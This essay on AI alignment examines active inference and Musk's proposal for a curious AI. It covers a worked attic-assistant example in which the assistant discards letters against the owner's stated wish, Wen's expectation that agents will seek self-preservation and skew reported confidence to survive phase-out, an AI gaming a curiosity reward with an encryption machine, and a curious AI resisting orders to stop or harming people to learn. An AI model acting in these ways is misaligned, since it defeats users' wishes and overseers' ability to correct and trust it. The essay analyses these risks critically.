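In an assistance game, the robot's score is how well things go for a human. Active inference, a framework for building agents, instead scores an agent on how well its observations fit its own model. It is based on the free energy principle, a theory of living things. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle to explain how the brain's cortex responds to signals, and later extended it to the whole brain. The announcement of the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) lists immunology, narrative psychology and AI among the fields it has since spread to. Its advocates in AI include VERSES, a Los Angeles company for which Friston has worked.

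### Surprise and variational free energy

Anything that lasts must keep a boundary between itself and its surroundings, which it can do only while conditions stay within certain limits. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from VERSES, argue that such a thing behaves as if it had a model of its usual conditions and kept collecting evidence for that model. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water. They apply the idea very widely, and say that even the inside of a rock "knows", in a sense, that its surroundings are below rock's melting point.

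Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model assigned to what the agent then observed. An observation assigned a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one assigned a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero. Entropy is average surprise (*From Representation to Enactment*, 2025, glossary), so an agent that is unsure what it will see next should expect to be surprised. Papers on active inference usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

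To calculate its surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up the contributions of every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. There are usually far too many. Active inference agents therefore minimise variational free energy, which an agent can work out from its own belief:

$$F = D\big(b(w)\,\|\,P(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\log_2 P(o \mid w)\big]$$

Here $P(w)$ is what the agent believed about the world before it made the observation $o$, and $b(w)$ is what it believes now. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is complexity, or how far the agent has moved from its earlier belief. The term after the minus sign is accuracy, or how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Rearranging the formula gives

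$$F = D\big(b(w)\,\|\,P(w \mid o)\big) - \log_2 P(o)$$

where the last part, $-\log_2 P(o)$, is the surprise. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when the agent believes exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose the assistant in the attic thinks there is a 10% chance that the roof leaks. It then finds a damp patch on the box. A leaking roof would produce such a patch nine times in ten, and a sound roof one time in ten. The patch therefore had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and its surprise is 2.47 bits. The assistant could react in several ways:

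| What the assistant now believes | Entropy of that belief | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a leak, as before | 0.47 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Certain that the roof leaks | 0 bits | 3.47 bits |
| 50% chance of a leak, as Bayes' rule prescribes | 1 bit | 2.47 bits |

Of the three beliefs, the most uncertain has the lowest free energy, and the one with no uncertainty has the highest. So an agent that minimises variational free energy tries to hold the belief that the evidence supports, rather than simply to feel sure. This is close to calibrated uncertainty.

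The agent can lower its free energy to 2.47 bits by changing its belief, but no further. To be less surprised in future, it must improve its model or act so that it observes something else. Friston and colleagues describe perception, learning and action as three ways of raising model evidence, the probability that a model assigns to what the agent observes. They write that an agent needs to optimise only model evidence, "assuming that the model encodes preferences in terms of prior beliefs". Without those preferences, an agent that acted to avoid surprise might look for a dark, silent room.

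### Planning with expected free energy

An agent choosing a plan has not yet seen the result, so it cannot calculate the free energy of its next observation. It scores each possible action $a$ by its expected free energy instead, and takes the action with the lowest score:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(b' \,\|\, b_a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 C(o)\big]$$

In the first term, $b_a$ is the belief the agent would hold after acting but before looking, and $b'$ is its belief after looking. The average distance between them is the expected information gain. In the second term, $C(o)$ is a probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent is built to bring about, which researchers call the agent's prior preferences. The less probable an outcome is under $C$, the more it adds to the score.

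Suppose a designer builds the attic assistant this way and encodes a preference for a clear attic as a probability of 0.6 for clear and 0.4 for cluttered. As before, the assistant estimates an 80% chance that the owner wants the old letters gone. It can throw the box away while she is out, or leave it for now and ask her.

Throwing the box away clears the attic, which adds −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits, and the assistant learns nothing about her wishes, so the total stays at 0.74 bits. Asking leaves the attic cluttered for now, which adds −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits, but it removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what she wants, so the total is 0.60 bits. The assistant asks because that total is lower.

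If she tells it to keep the letters, the assistant has nothing more to learn by asking. Leaving the box now scores 1.32 bits and throwing it away still scores 0.74, so the assistant throws the letters away. It asked because her answer would be informative, but her answer did not change the preference it acted on.

The strength of the preference also decides whether the assistant asks at all:

| Probability that the designer gives to a clear attic | Throw the box away | Ask the owner | What the assistant does first |
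|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no preference) | 1.00 | 0.28 | Asks |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.60 | Asks |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.60 | Throws the box away |

A careful designer would write different preferences, perhaps for the owner being pleased with the result. The owner's answer would then change which action scored best, and the assistant would keep the letters. But the designer would have to decide which observations count as the owner being pleased. This is much like the problem of writing down what people want, which led Russell to leave the objective open.

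### Several formulas under one name

Expected free energy has more than one definition. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that the usual formula is not actually the expected value of a variational free energy, and that some surveys and tutorials adopt it without trying to justify it. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the expected free energy*, tried to derive four common versions from a single starting point:

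- *Information gain and pragmatic value* is the version in the attic example. Pragmatic value is the part that depends on preferences.
- *Risk over observations and ambiguity* compares what the agent predicts it will observe with what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.
- *Risk over states and ambiguity* makes the same comparison for the underlying states of the world.
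- *Entropy and expected energy* favours actions that could lead to many different states, so that the agent keeps its options open, while also favouring the states it prefers.

The last version rewards the agent for uncertainty about which state it will be in, though people often describe active inference as minimising uncertainty.

The other three versions can be derived from risk over observations, two of them as upper bounds, but nobody has yet given a rigorous reason for starting there. Risk over states has a rigorous justification, but only the entropy version can be derived from it. Champion and colleagues also found that a designer who needs preferences over both states and observations cannot choose them freely. Their example amounts to a sensor with two readings and two possible states of the world, where the sensor matches the true state 60% of the time. No mixture of states can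 make the first reading appear more than 60% of the time. If the designer specifies a preference for seeing it 80% of the time, the matching preferences over states would be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities.

A designer can still build a working agent by using one kind of preference with the formula that suits it. But agents built on different versions may not be equivalent. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (October 2026) also warns against assuming the versions are interchangeable.

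*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result showing that minimising expected free energy can be recast as minimising variational free energy, provided that the agent's model contains extra "epistemic priors". On that account, a designer who wants a curious agent has to add these priors to the model, because ordinary inference about the present does not produce curiosity.

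### Where an agent's values come from

Friston and colleagues say that prior preferences describe how likely it is, from the agent's point of view, that "this would happen to me". Some preferences are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are vague, such as preferring coffee to tea in the morning. They treat Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, as a special case where the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and very vague preferences about all others.

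A designer writes these preferences into most active inference agents, although some versions learn them. The standard agent is therefore uncertain about the world but has fixed preferences, whereas the robot in an assistance game is uncertain about what it should aim for.

A reader could miss this difference because $C$ is itself a probability distribution. In the attic example, the 0.6 sets how strongly the assistant favours one outcome over the other, but it could be misread as 60% confidence that the owner wants a clear attic. The assistant's belief about her wishes is the separate figure of 80%. Her answer changes that figure but not the 0.6, which the designer set.

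Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, use a small simulation in *Active Inference* (2026) to show how preferences and information work together. An agent starts in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one randomly chosen arm and an electric shock in the other. It can enter either arm, which traps it there, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The researchers gave the agent a preference for cheese and let it plan only one step ahead. It still goes to the cue, because the cue provides one bit of information and the score counts information directly. An agent that valued information only as a means to cheese would have to plan two steps ahead to find a reason to go there.

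Changing the agent's preference changes its behaviour. If it prefers to see the same thing twice in a row, it goes straight into one of the arms, because what it finds there never changes.

Wilson and colleagues suggest a refinement: an agent would seek information only about the kinds of observation it has preferences about, which would stop it from wasting time on trivia. In the attic example, however, this would also remove the assistant's only reason to ask the owner about the letters. The designer gave the assistant a preference about the state of the attic but none about the owner's answers, so it would throw the letters away without consulting her.

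### "Single objective": how the slogans mislead

Technical papers generally state both parts of the score. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) splits expected free energy into expected value and expected information gain, and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes it as information gain with added costs or constraints. An active inference agent has the goal of minimising uncertainty only if its preferences are flat, as in the first row of the attic table.

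VERSES has described its systems differently. In a summary of Friston's remarks, VERSES's *Monthly Newsletter October 2025* (2025) says that the "single objective is to reduce uncertainty", and that this makes the company's AI naturally curious and intelligent. VERSES's *R&D Overview*, an undated web page, defines the most basic active inference agent as one that seeks both information and preferred outcomes. It then explains the agent's curiosity by naming "uncertainty minimization, as opposed to reward maximization" as the driving force. The white paper gives almost the same definition without that explanation.

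The slogan has a technical justification. If an agent's model treats preferred outcomes as the expected ones, an unwanted outcome counts as surprising, so avoiding surprise includes getting what the agent prefers. But this only moves the agent's values into its expectations. A customer who reads that a system aims only to reduce uncertainty might not think to ask who chose those expectations, even though they determined what happened to the letters in the attic.

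### The safety case

Proponents give several reasons to expect active inference systems to be safer than other kinds of AI. The white paper emphasises that people could inspect such systems. Friston and colleagues propose models with explicit categories, so an auditor could ask what a system believes and trace how it reached a conclusion. In the attic example, an auditor who found the preference for a clear attic could foresee the trouble before anyone switched the assistant on.

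That advantage depends on the model remaining readable. Champion and colleagues note that when an agent learns its own categories with deep neural networks, the categories may be tangled and hard to interpret, which makes it difficult even to state preferences about them. Wen (2025), a researcher at IBM, favours active inference on safety grounds in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, but says that in complex environments even the usual tables of numbers are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network.

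Friston and colleagues also expect curiosity and shared models to help. They write that a truly intelligent system would become curious about people and want to know what they are likely to choose. Systems that model people's minds could take their perspective, and agents that share a model of the world could predict one another and cooperate. This would give an AI better information about people, but whether it used that information for their benefit would depend on its preferences, as with the assistant that asked about the letters and then discarded them.

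The white paper acknowledges some of the ways this could go wrong. It aims to avoid relationships like those between predators and prey, and collective systems that eliminate a healthy diversity of views. It cites a study in which agents that preferred certain partners formed echo chambers. It also warns about bias and abuse of power, and says that addressing them will probably take social policies, regulation and ethical norms as well as technology. The means of correction it offers is inspection, which would let people find and address biases. It describes no shutdown mechanism and gives no reason why an agent would accept one.

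The boldest claim is on VERSES's web page, which says under the heading "Intrinsic safety" that the company's agents rest on principles such as alignment and empathy, and "maximize safety at all levels". It also says that safe AI needs built-in governance, and points to open standards that VERSES has been developing with the IEEE, an engineering association. Such standards could require an off switch, but the page does not describe one or explain how an agent's objective would make the agent empathetic.

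#### Wen's proposal

Wen offers the most detailed design of the three. A large language model would write out an agent's beliefs and preferences in ordinary sentences, which people could read and edit. The system would consist of many agents in a hierarchy, with humans at the top sending instructions down and agents reporting unexpected results back up. The designers would put unchangeable safety rules into the prompts, and an error in a lower agent could not spread without approval from a higher level.

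Wen also claims that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility", meaning it makes an AI more willing to accept correction. An agent might learn from a correction how to avoid being corrected again, but it could also avoid the surprise by preventing people from correcting it. Either would reduce surprise, and which it chooses depends on its model, its preferences and the options available. Wen's hierarchy provides a more definite route for correction, because the people at the top can change the preferences they pass down. The agents would then be following commands and would not need to be unsure what people want.

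Other parts of the design could undermine these controls. When a system keeps making errors it cannot fix, a high-level agent may create new agents with different beliefs and preferences. Wen does not explain how the supposedly unchangeable rules would remain in force when this happens. Wen also expects agents to develop forms of self-preservation, possibly including "strategic uncertainty calibration", and recommends watching how obsolete agents try to survive being phased out. If agents adjusted their reported confidence to survive, people could no longer rely on reading their beliefs.

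One of the design's internal checks is also weaker than it sounds. The language model would compare plans using two versions of expected free energy, and keep revising its reasoning until they agreed. One version combines information gain with pragmatic value, and the other combines risk over observations with ambiguity. Champion and colleagues show that the two are the same quantity, so a disagreement would reveal a mistake in the reasoning. The check could not detect a harmful preference, because both versions use the same preferences.

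Wen calls the work conceptual and says that its predictions remain hypothetical. Wen has not run the proposed tests, which would measure how agents respond to human feedback mid-task and whether their original constraints survive. The paper does not propose a shutdown mechanism.

### Byrnes's objection and the replies

The free energy principle applies to rocks as well as people, so it may not help much in predicting what any particular AI will do. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes argues that the principle is a tautology, meaning that it follows from its own premises and no observation could refute it. The premises are roughly that something maintains itself and holds together. Many of the principle's supporters agree that it is a tautology. Byrnes adds that mathematical theorems are tautologies too, and some are extremely useful, so the question is whether this one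 is useful to anybody.

Byrnes thinks that describing a system in terms of predictions usually makes it harder to understand. A simple thermostat has a metal coil that moves with the temperature and turns on a heater. In the language of active inference, the system "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the coil stuck slightly, or if two thermostats both had to call for heat before the heater came on. He expects these questions to be easy for someone who thinks of the thermostat as an ordinary control system and hard for someone who thinks in terms of predictions. The "prediction" also doesn't explain why the room should be at 20 degrees instead of 30, which depends on how the dial is set.

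Byrnes also objects to using one word for such different things. A weather-forecasting computer makes an explicit prediction, which it can check against what happens and correct, while a thermostat only behaves as if it had made one. He argues that the brain needs partly different methods for changing its predictions to fit the world and for changing the world to fit its predictions. When a prediction fails, the brain finds out what it should have predicted, but when an action fails, nothing shows it which other action would have worked. In December 2024 he added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which he considers deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

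*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle's generality. It argues that alignment researchers need concepts that apply to many designs, because nobody knows how future AI systems will work, and that active inference supplies one by treating goals as beliefs about the future. Byrnes had complained that he had never seen the principle produce a useful claim about brains. The reply cites DishBrain, a culture of living neurons connected to the video game Pong, as a counterexample. Its developers drew on the theory to design their experiment and found signs of learning within five minutes of play.

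The reply nevertheless concedes the point that matters most for safety, which is that active inference takes the agent's preferences as given. The free energy principle alone concerns beliefs about the present and is not a theory of agency. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, which are the agent's preferences. The reply suggests that the principle does not need to explain where these preferences come from, because other theories of agency also start from assumptions.

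In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader compared the free energy principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion that physicists find indispensable. Byrnes replied that nobody can work out that stars burn hydrogen from Hamiltonian mechanics alone. Likewise, he said, the free energy principle cannot show that a particular organism learns a model of its environment, since a simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment might have nothing to learn.

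Jeff Beck, a defender of the principle, replied that it is meant to define an agent precisely, and that a definition is supposed to be a tautology. He also proposed using it for safety. Developers would record how people act in some area of work and what results they get, and train an AI to reproduce both patterns. They could then ask for somewhat better results while keeping the pattern of actions the same, so that an AI told to end hunger could not do it by drastic means. Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that the proposal would be practical, because much of what people do at work, such as brainstorming, is invisible, and because new ideas require doing things that are not in the record. Beck's proposal would take an AI's preferences from human behaviour, so its safety would come from the data people chose, not from the principle itself.

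Work from 2026 gives a better answer to Byrnes's point about wanting and expecting. Wilson and colleagues distinguish an agent's beliefs, which describe the state it thinks it is in, from its prior preferences, which describe outcomes it "wants" and may not yet have. Champion and colleagues similarly distinguish the distribution of observations an agent prefers from the one it predicts, and say that some earlier papers confused them. This distinction answers the objection that active inference cannot represent an unfulfilled wish. It also makes the claim of a single objective harder to defend, because somebody has to supply the preferences separately.

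### What proponents say in 2026

Some leading supporters have become more measured. Maxwell Ramstead, a co-author of the white paper and now co-founder of the company Noumenal Labs, gave a lecture in September 2026 on what the free energy principle is. The abstract on the University of Twente page describes the principle as potentially "extremely useful" but says the lecture will explain why in some respects it has "yet to live up to the hype". The October paper on integrated information makes the related technical point that calculating a system's free energy does not show that the system has an explicit model, updates its beliefs or minimises free energy in its physical behaviour.

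Wilson and colleagues have moved towards treating an agent's preferences as the main thing for people to govern. They measure an agent's empowerment, which is how much its choice of action can affect what it observes next. In the maze, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at the start, none once it is trapped in an arm and about 1.58 bits after visiting the cue. They conclude that people can govern the least empowered agents with physical constraints, but that highly empowered agents need social or normative influence, or changes to their preferences.

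The maze supports the first part of this argument, since gathering information there gives the agent more influence over what happens. It provides no evidence about governance, because the researchers did not try to restrain the agent, correct it, or change its preferences while it was running. If they are right that external controls become less effective, people would need to be able to change an AI's preferences after deployment, but the agent in the maze has no preference for letting them do so.

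## Would an AI that only wants to understand the universe be safe for people?

Active inference agents need preferences, and a designer usually has to choose them. Elon Musk hopes to avoid choosing moral preferences for an AI. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed an AI that aims above all to understand the universe, and argued that it would favour humanity because people are interesting. Its final goal would be to reduce its own uncertainty about the world, and it would keep people around because they help it do so.

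### The case for curiosity

In a live discussion on Twitter, Musk called a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking AI the safest kind to build (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together.

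Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasons in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). A designer who programs morality into an AI has to choose whose. Making the AI curious instead seems to avoid this question, because people are more complex than rocks whatever anyone's moral views are. Curiosity would also give an AI a reason to keep people alive after they stopped being useful as workers. Alexander sympathises with this reasoning and finds it creepy to program one culture's values into a powerful machine.

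Musk also worried about what he called the morality inversion problem. Training an AI to have a good character might also teach it the opposite character, and a small disturbance could then make it switch. Researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Alexander sees little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he tried to get it to praise Hitler, it refused. He adds that if the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because an AI trained to find people fascinating could switch to preferring moon rocks.

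### From curiosity to truth, beauty and curiosity

Musk has since added to the proposal. In a November 2025 interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for an AI, according to Soap Central's *Elon Musk lists the "three most important" things for AI*. In a fuller statement, which Quotewise reproduces without a date, he says that truth will keep AI from going insane, curiosity "will foster humanity", and a sense of beauty will make the future great.

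Musk gave his most detailed argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, and it relies on truth and curiosity but not beauty. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Musk argued that an AI can do that only if it exists and is curious, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. It would also be curious about where humanity will go, so it should want humanity to continue. When Patel asked why it would not find robots more interesting, Musk answered that wiping out humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information about how people might have developed.

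That answer is the best part of his case. It requires only that people be different from everything else and take few resources to preserve, not that they be the most interesting thing in the universe.

Musk also argues for truthfulness, because he thinks developers could drive an AI insane by making it say things it doesn't believe or accept principles that contradict each other. His example is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was told to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead concludes that HAL did what its instructions required and not what the people who gave them wanted. An AI told to understand the universe could likewise follow that instruction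 in a way its developers didn't want.

Musk does not claim the plan is certain to work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. When the interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI ending humanity, he did not dispute the figure. He repeated the proposal to his biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview broadcast that October. In the Chinese translation that Huxiu published, he says a curious system would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample, and he compares people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

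### Schmidhuber's earlier version

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped to invent an influential type of neural network, had worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines it precisely. An agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity is such a shortcut, because one formula replaces long records of how different objects fell. If $L_t(h)$ is the number of bits the agent needs to store its history $h$ after learning step $t$, its curiosity reward for that step is the number of bits it has saved:

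$$r_t = L_{t-1}(h) - L_t(h)$$

Suppose a set of observations takes 1,000 bits to store. The agent discovers a pattern that reduces this to 600 bits, then refines the pattern to reach 590, and can't compress the observations any further. Its rewards are 400, 10 and then 0. In Schmidhuber's terms, the observations are now more beautiful to the agent because they have a simpler description, but they are no longer interesting.

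He later used curiosity to reassure people about superintelligent machines. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that such machines will be extremely interested in people and in their own origins "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation". In the long run, he expected them to care much more about other AIs and to leave for space, where there is far more sunlight. He also told the consulting firm BCG in an interview that being smarter than ants is no reason to kill them.

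Schmidhuber and Musk start from the same idea, but Musk expects the machines' lasting interest in people to keep people safe, while Schmidhuber expects that interest to fade and relies on the machines having reasons to go elsewhere.

### Interest is not care

Alexander remarks that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn more by keeping people in tanks and poking them.

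Musk's comparison with chimpanzees does not answer this. Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have created protected areas for them. But curiosity also led scientists to keep chimpanzees in laboratories. The people who campaigned for reserves generally wanted the animals to survive, which is a preference about chimpanzees and not a desire for information.

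Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that people could hope for. Musk said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." The reminder would be unnecessary if curiosity already led Grok to do that.

Schmidhuber himself accidentally provides a counterexample. When The Hindu asked him whether AI could learn ethics, he compared it to raising children, saying that adults let them be curious and explore but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. The child with the lens is curious about ants but still has to learn from someone else not to burn them.

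A curious AI would not necessarily be cruel, but it would treat people well only when that was the best way to learn. Some things can be learned only from people who live freely, and an AI that wanted to know what they would do if nobody interfered would have to leave them alone.

### When people stop being interesting

An AI that only wants to understand the universe might have no reason to keep people happy once it has learned how happy people behave. Under Schmidhuber's formula, an agent that earns 400 for finding a pattern earns nothing for looking at it again. Alexander makes the same point with rats. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

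People keep inventing things, changing their institutions and having children, so a civilisation may never run out of new patterns for an AI to learn. Musk's question about where humanity will go depends on this. But an AI that maximises learning would have reason to keep studying people only if they taught it more than anything else it could study with the same resources. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of human flourishing, such an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting. Schmidhuber expects other AIs to compete with people for its attention.

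Musk told Patel that large numbers of identical robots would be dull. Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make its robots different. He also objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives such as rocks. A maximiser compares humanity with every other arrangement of the same matter, and people could easily be more interesting than Mars without being among the most interesting arrangements.

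### Why study living people?

An AI could also learn about people without preserving human society. Alexander imagines it dissecting a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulating humans in contrived situations. The simulations could be crude if they taught it enough, like those in the computer game *SimCity*, which represents citizens as little more than preferences about traffic.

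This objection depends on what the AI wants to know. A simulation can show how creatures like us tend to behave, and unlike history, it can be run thousands of times under different conditions. But it cannot reliably predict what humanity will actually do over the next thousand years, because small errors in the starting data would grow. An AI that wanted to know humanity's actual future would therefore have a reason to keep real people around.

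Even then, it matters whether the AI values having the answer or finding it out. Mowshowitz points out that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An AI that only wanted to be certain of the answer could get it by killing everyone, while one that wanted to learn as it watched would have to let events continue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that an AI that valued truth more than anything else would kill people, because keeping them happy and free is "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding things out. They make this argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence.

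Musk's direct answer to this is that an AI would gain very little by destroying humanity. Schmidhuber says that space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth, so by that figure, an AI that left Earth to people would give up about a billionth of the available energy. The small size of that loss would matter a great deal if the AI needed a strong reason to act, but a pure maximiser would act for even a small gain. It would compare an Earth full of free people with an Earth full of laboratories, telescopes or computers, and choose whichever taught it most. Yudkowsky and Soares do not prove that it would reject the Earth full of free people, but Musk has given no reason to think it would choose it. His argument shows at most that the AI would keep some people, or enough information to reconstruct them.

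### An empty world is easy to know

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and at any moment each is equally likely to be at home or out. An AI whose goal is to know who is at home starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty. It can remove this uncertainty by watching every house, but it has to keep watching because people keep moving. If the town had no residents, the AI's uncertainty would be zero and would stay there without any watching.

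Alexander describes the same problem on a larger scale. An AI trained to be curious might end up wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system. While it was weak, it would explore jungles and send probes to Neptune, and would look admirably curious. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain that it knew every fact about an empty one.

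Schmidhuber's agent would not do this. His paper notes that an agent that always stays in the dark soon has nothing left to learn, so an empty world would earn it nothing. A screen of random noise would earn it nothing either, because noise contains no pattern to discover. An agent rewarded simply for unpredictability would prefer the noise to people. "Curiosity" can mean any of these goals, and they fail in different ways:

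| What the AI tries to maximise | An emptied world | A screen of random noise | People it already understands well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the world | Best possible | Very poor | Worse than an emptied world |
| Unpredictable observations | Worst possible | Best possible | Worse than noise |
| Learning progress | No reward | No reward | Little reward |

Learning progress is the best of these goals, but it can also be maximized in an odd way. Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, and Yudkowsky challenged him from the audience. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a later talk, Yudkowsky recalls saying that the best way to earn this reward is to build a machine that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

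Suppose the machine picks a secret 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt a string of a million 1s. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. When the machine reveals the key, the AI can replace the stored data with the key and a short description of how the data was made, and it collects a reward of nearly a million bits. The machine then picks a new key and starts again. Schmidhuber had expected his agents to do science and make art, but an AI could earn more reward from this machine than from either, without discovering anything.

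A designer could exclude patterns that the AI had arranged itself, but would then have to define which discoveries count. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are maximized by something people would find very boring. To give an AI human curiosity, a designer would have to describe much of what people care about, since people are far more interested in gossip than in the number of valence electrons in carbon.

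### Could anyone train an AI to have this goal?

A separate objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI want to understand the universe. Alexander explains that developers reward behaviour that looks curious and punish behaviour that doesn't, but many goals would produce the same behaviour during training. One such goal is curiosity about things that already exist. An AI with that goal might forbid people to have children because more people would make the world harder to know.

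Yudkowsky and Soares offer Grok's behaviour in 2025 as evidence. xAI had instructed it not to avoid well-substantiated claims just because they were politically incorrect. According to If Anyone Builds It, Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. It also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which the company didn't want. xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Musk complained that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". After changing its standing instructions didn't work, he blamed the underlying model and planned to train new versions on cleaner data.

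These episodes are good evidence that in 2025 xAI could not reliably produce the character it wanted from a general description. The company asked for candid, well-supported answers, but its model produced slurs and flattery, and xAI addressed these problems one at a time.

The Grok incidents reveal much less about what a truly curious AI would do. Grok did not harm anyone in order to learn something. An AI that is too eager to please is failing to seek the truth, so its behaviour doesn't show how a successful truth-seeker would behave. The "MechaHitler" episode also followed a change in written instructions, which is a much weaker test than an attempt to train in a final goal. And Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's early behaviour has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence, so on their view Grok's behaviour, good or bad, is little evidence of a superintelligence's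 goals.

The objection applies equally to an AI that developers train to serve or obey people, and Alexander says that Musk is no worse off than anyone else in this respect. But he thinks curiosity makes some practical matters harder. Companies can test obedient AIs on ordinary office work and fix problems as the systems improve, but such work reveals little about an AI that only wants to understand things. An obedient AI could also help with alignment research, while a curious one might prefer to study insects. He speculates that narrowly missing the intended kind of curiosity would be unusually bad, since the resulting AI might want to vivisect people.

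Patel pressed Musk on how xAI would train Grok to seek the truth. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket engine designed by an AI either works or doesn't. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. An AI can seek accurate beliefs without being honest with others, and it needs accurate beliefs to lie successfully. Patel also noted that physicists made real discoveries while working for the Nazi and Soviet governments.

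Musk then turned to tools for looking inside an AI's mind, which would let engineers trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its origin in training. Such tools could help whatever the AI's goal, but only if somebody can still correct the AI after finding the fault. According to Mowshowitz, the members of xAI's safety team had left by early 2026, and Musk responded that safety was everyone's job there.

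### An AI that nobody can call back

Alexander ends his case by comparing two AIs that Musk could build. The first follows Musk's orders. He can order it to be as curious as possible, and if it starts vivisecting people, he can say "Stop!" and it will. The second has curiosity as its final goal, so he can't stop it this way. It would treat his order as one more fact about human behaviour, and obeying it would usually mean learning less.

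Alexander appreciates that Musk wants to avoid acting as a dictator. But by making an AI curious, Musk would still be choosing its goal for everyone, and he couldn't change his mind if the choice turned out badly. An obedient AI carries its own danger, because the person giving the orders may be wicked or foolish. Alexander hopes that many people will have AIs that follow different orders, so that power stays divided roughly as it is now.

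Musk would probably answer that people can't keep this control, since he thinks it foolish to assume they could control machines with a million times their combined intelligence. If he is right, the goal people give an AI matters more than their ability to give it orders. But that makes it more important to choose the goal well. The ability to stop the AI is most useful in the years before control is lost, when developers are still finding out whether they have made a mistake.

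Curiosity could instead be one value among several. Alexander agrees that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, and objects only to making it the whole alignment strategy. Schmidhuber's paper treats curiosity as an addition to other rewards, because most systems also have other problems to solve. Musk has moved in this direction by adding beauty as a value, but he hasn't said what he means by it. Schmidhuber's definition of beauty would give people little protection, because people are not simple and it calls the simplest of several comparable patterns the most beautiful.

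Concern for people would protect them more directly, as long as the AI gave it enough weight. Suppose an AI adds up human welfare and knowledge, and values each bit of knowledge at $k$ units of welfare. It would run an experiment that taught it 1,000 bits and reduced human welfare by 50 units if $k$ were more than 0.05. Somebody has to set $k$, and so decide how much harm to people a discovery is worth, which raises Musk's question again about whose morality to use.

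## What have agents trained to reduce uncertainty done?

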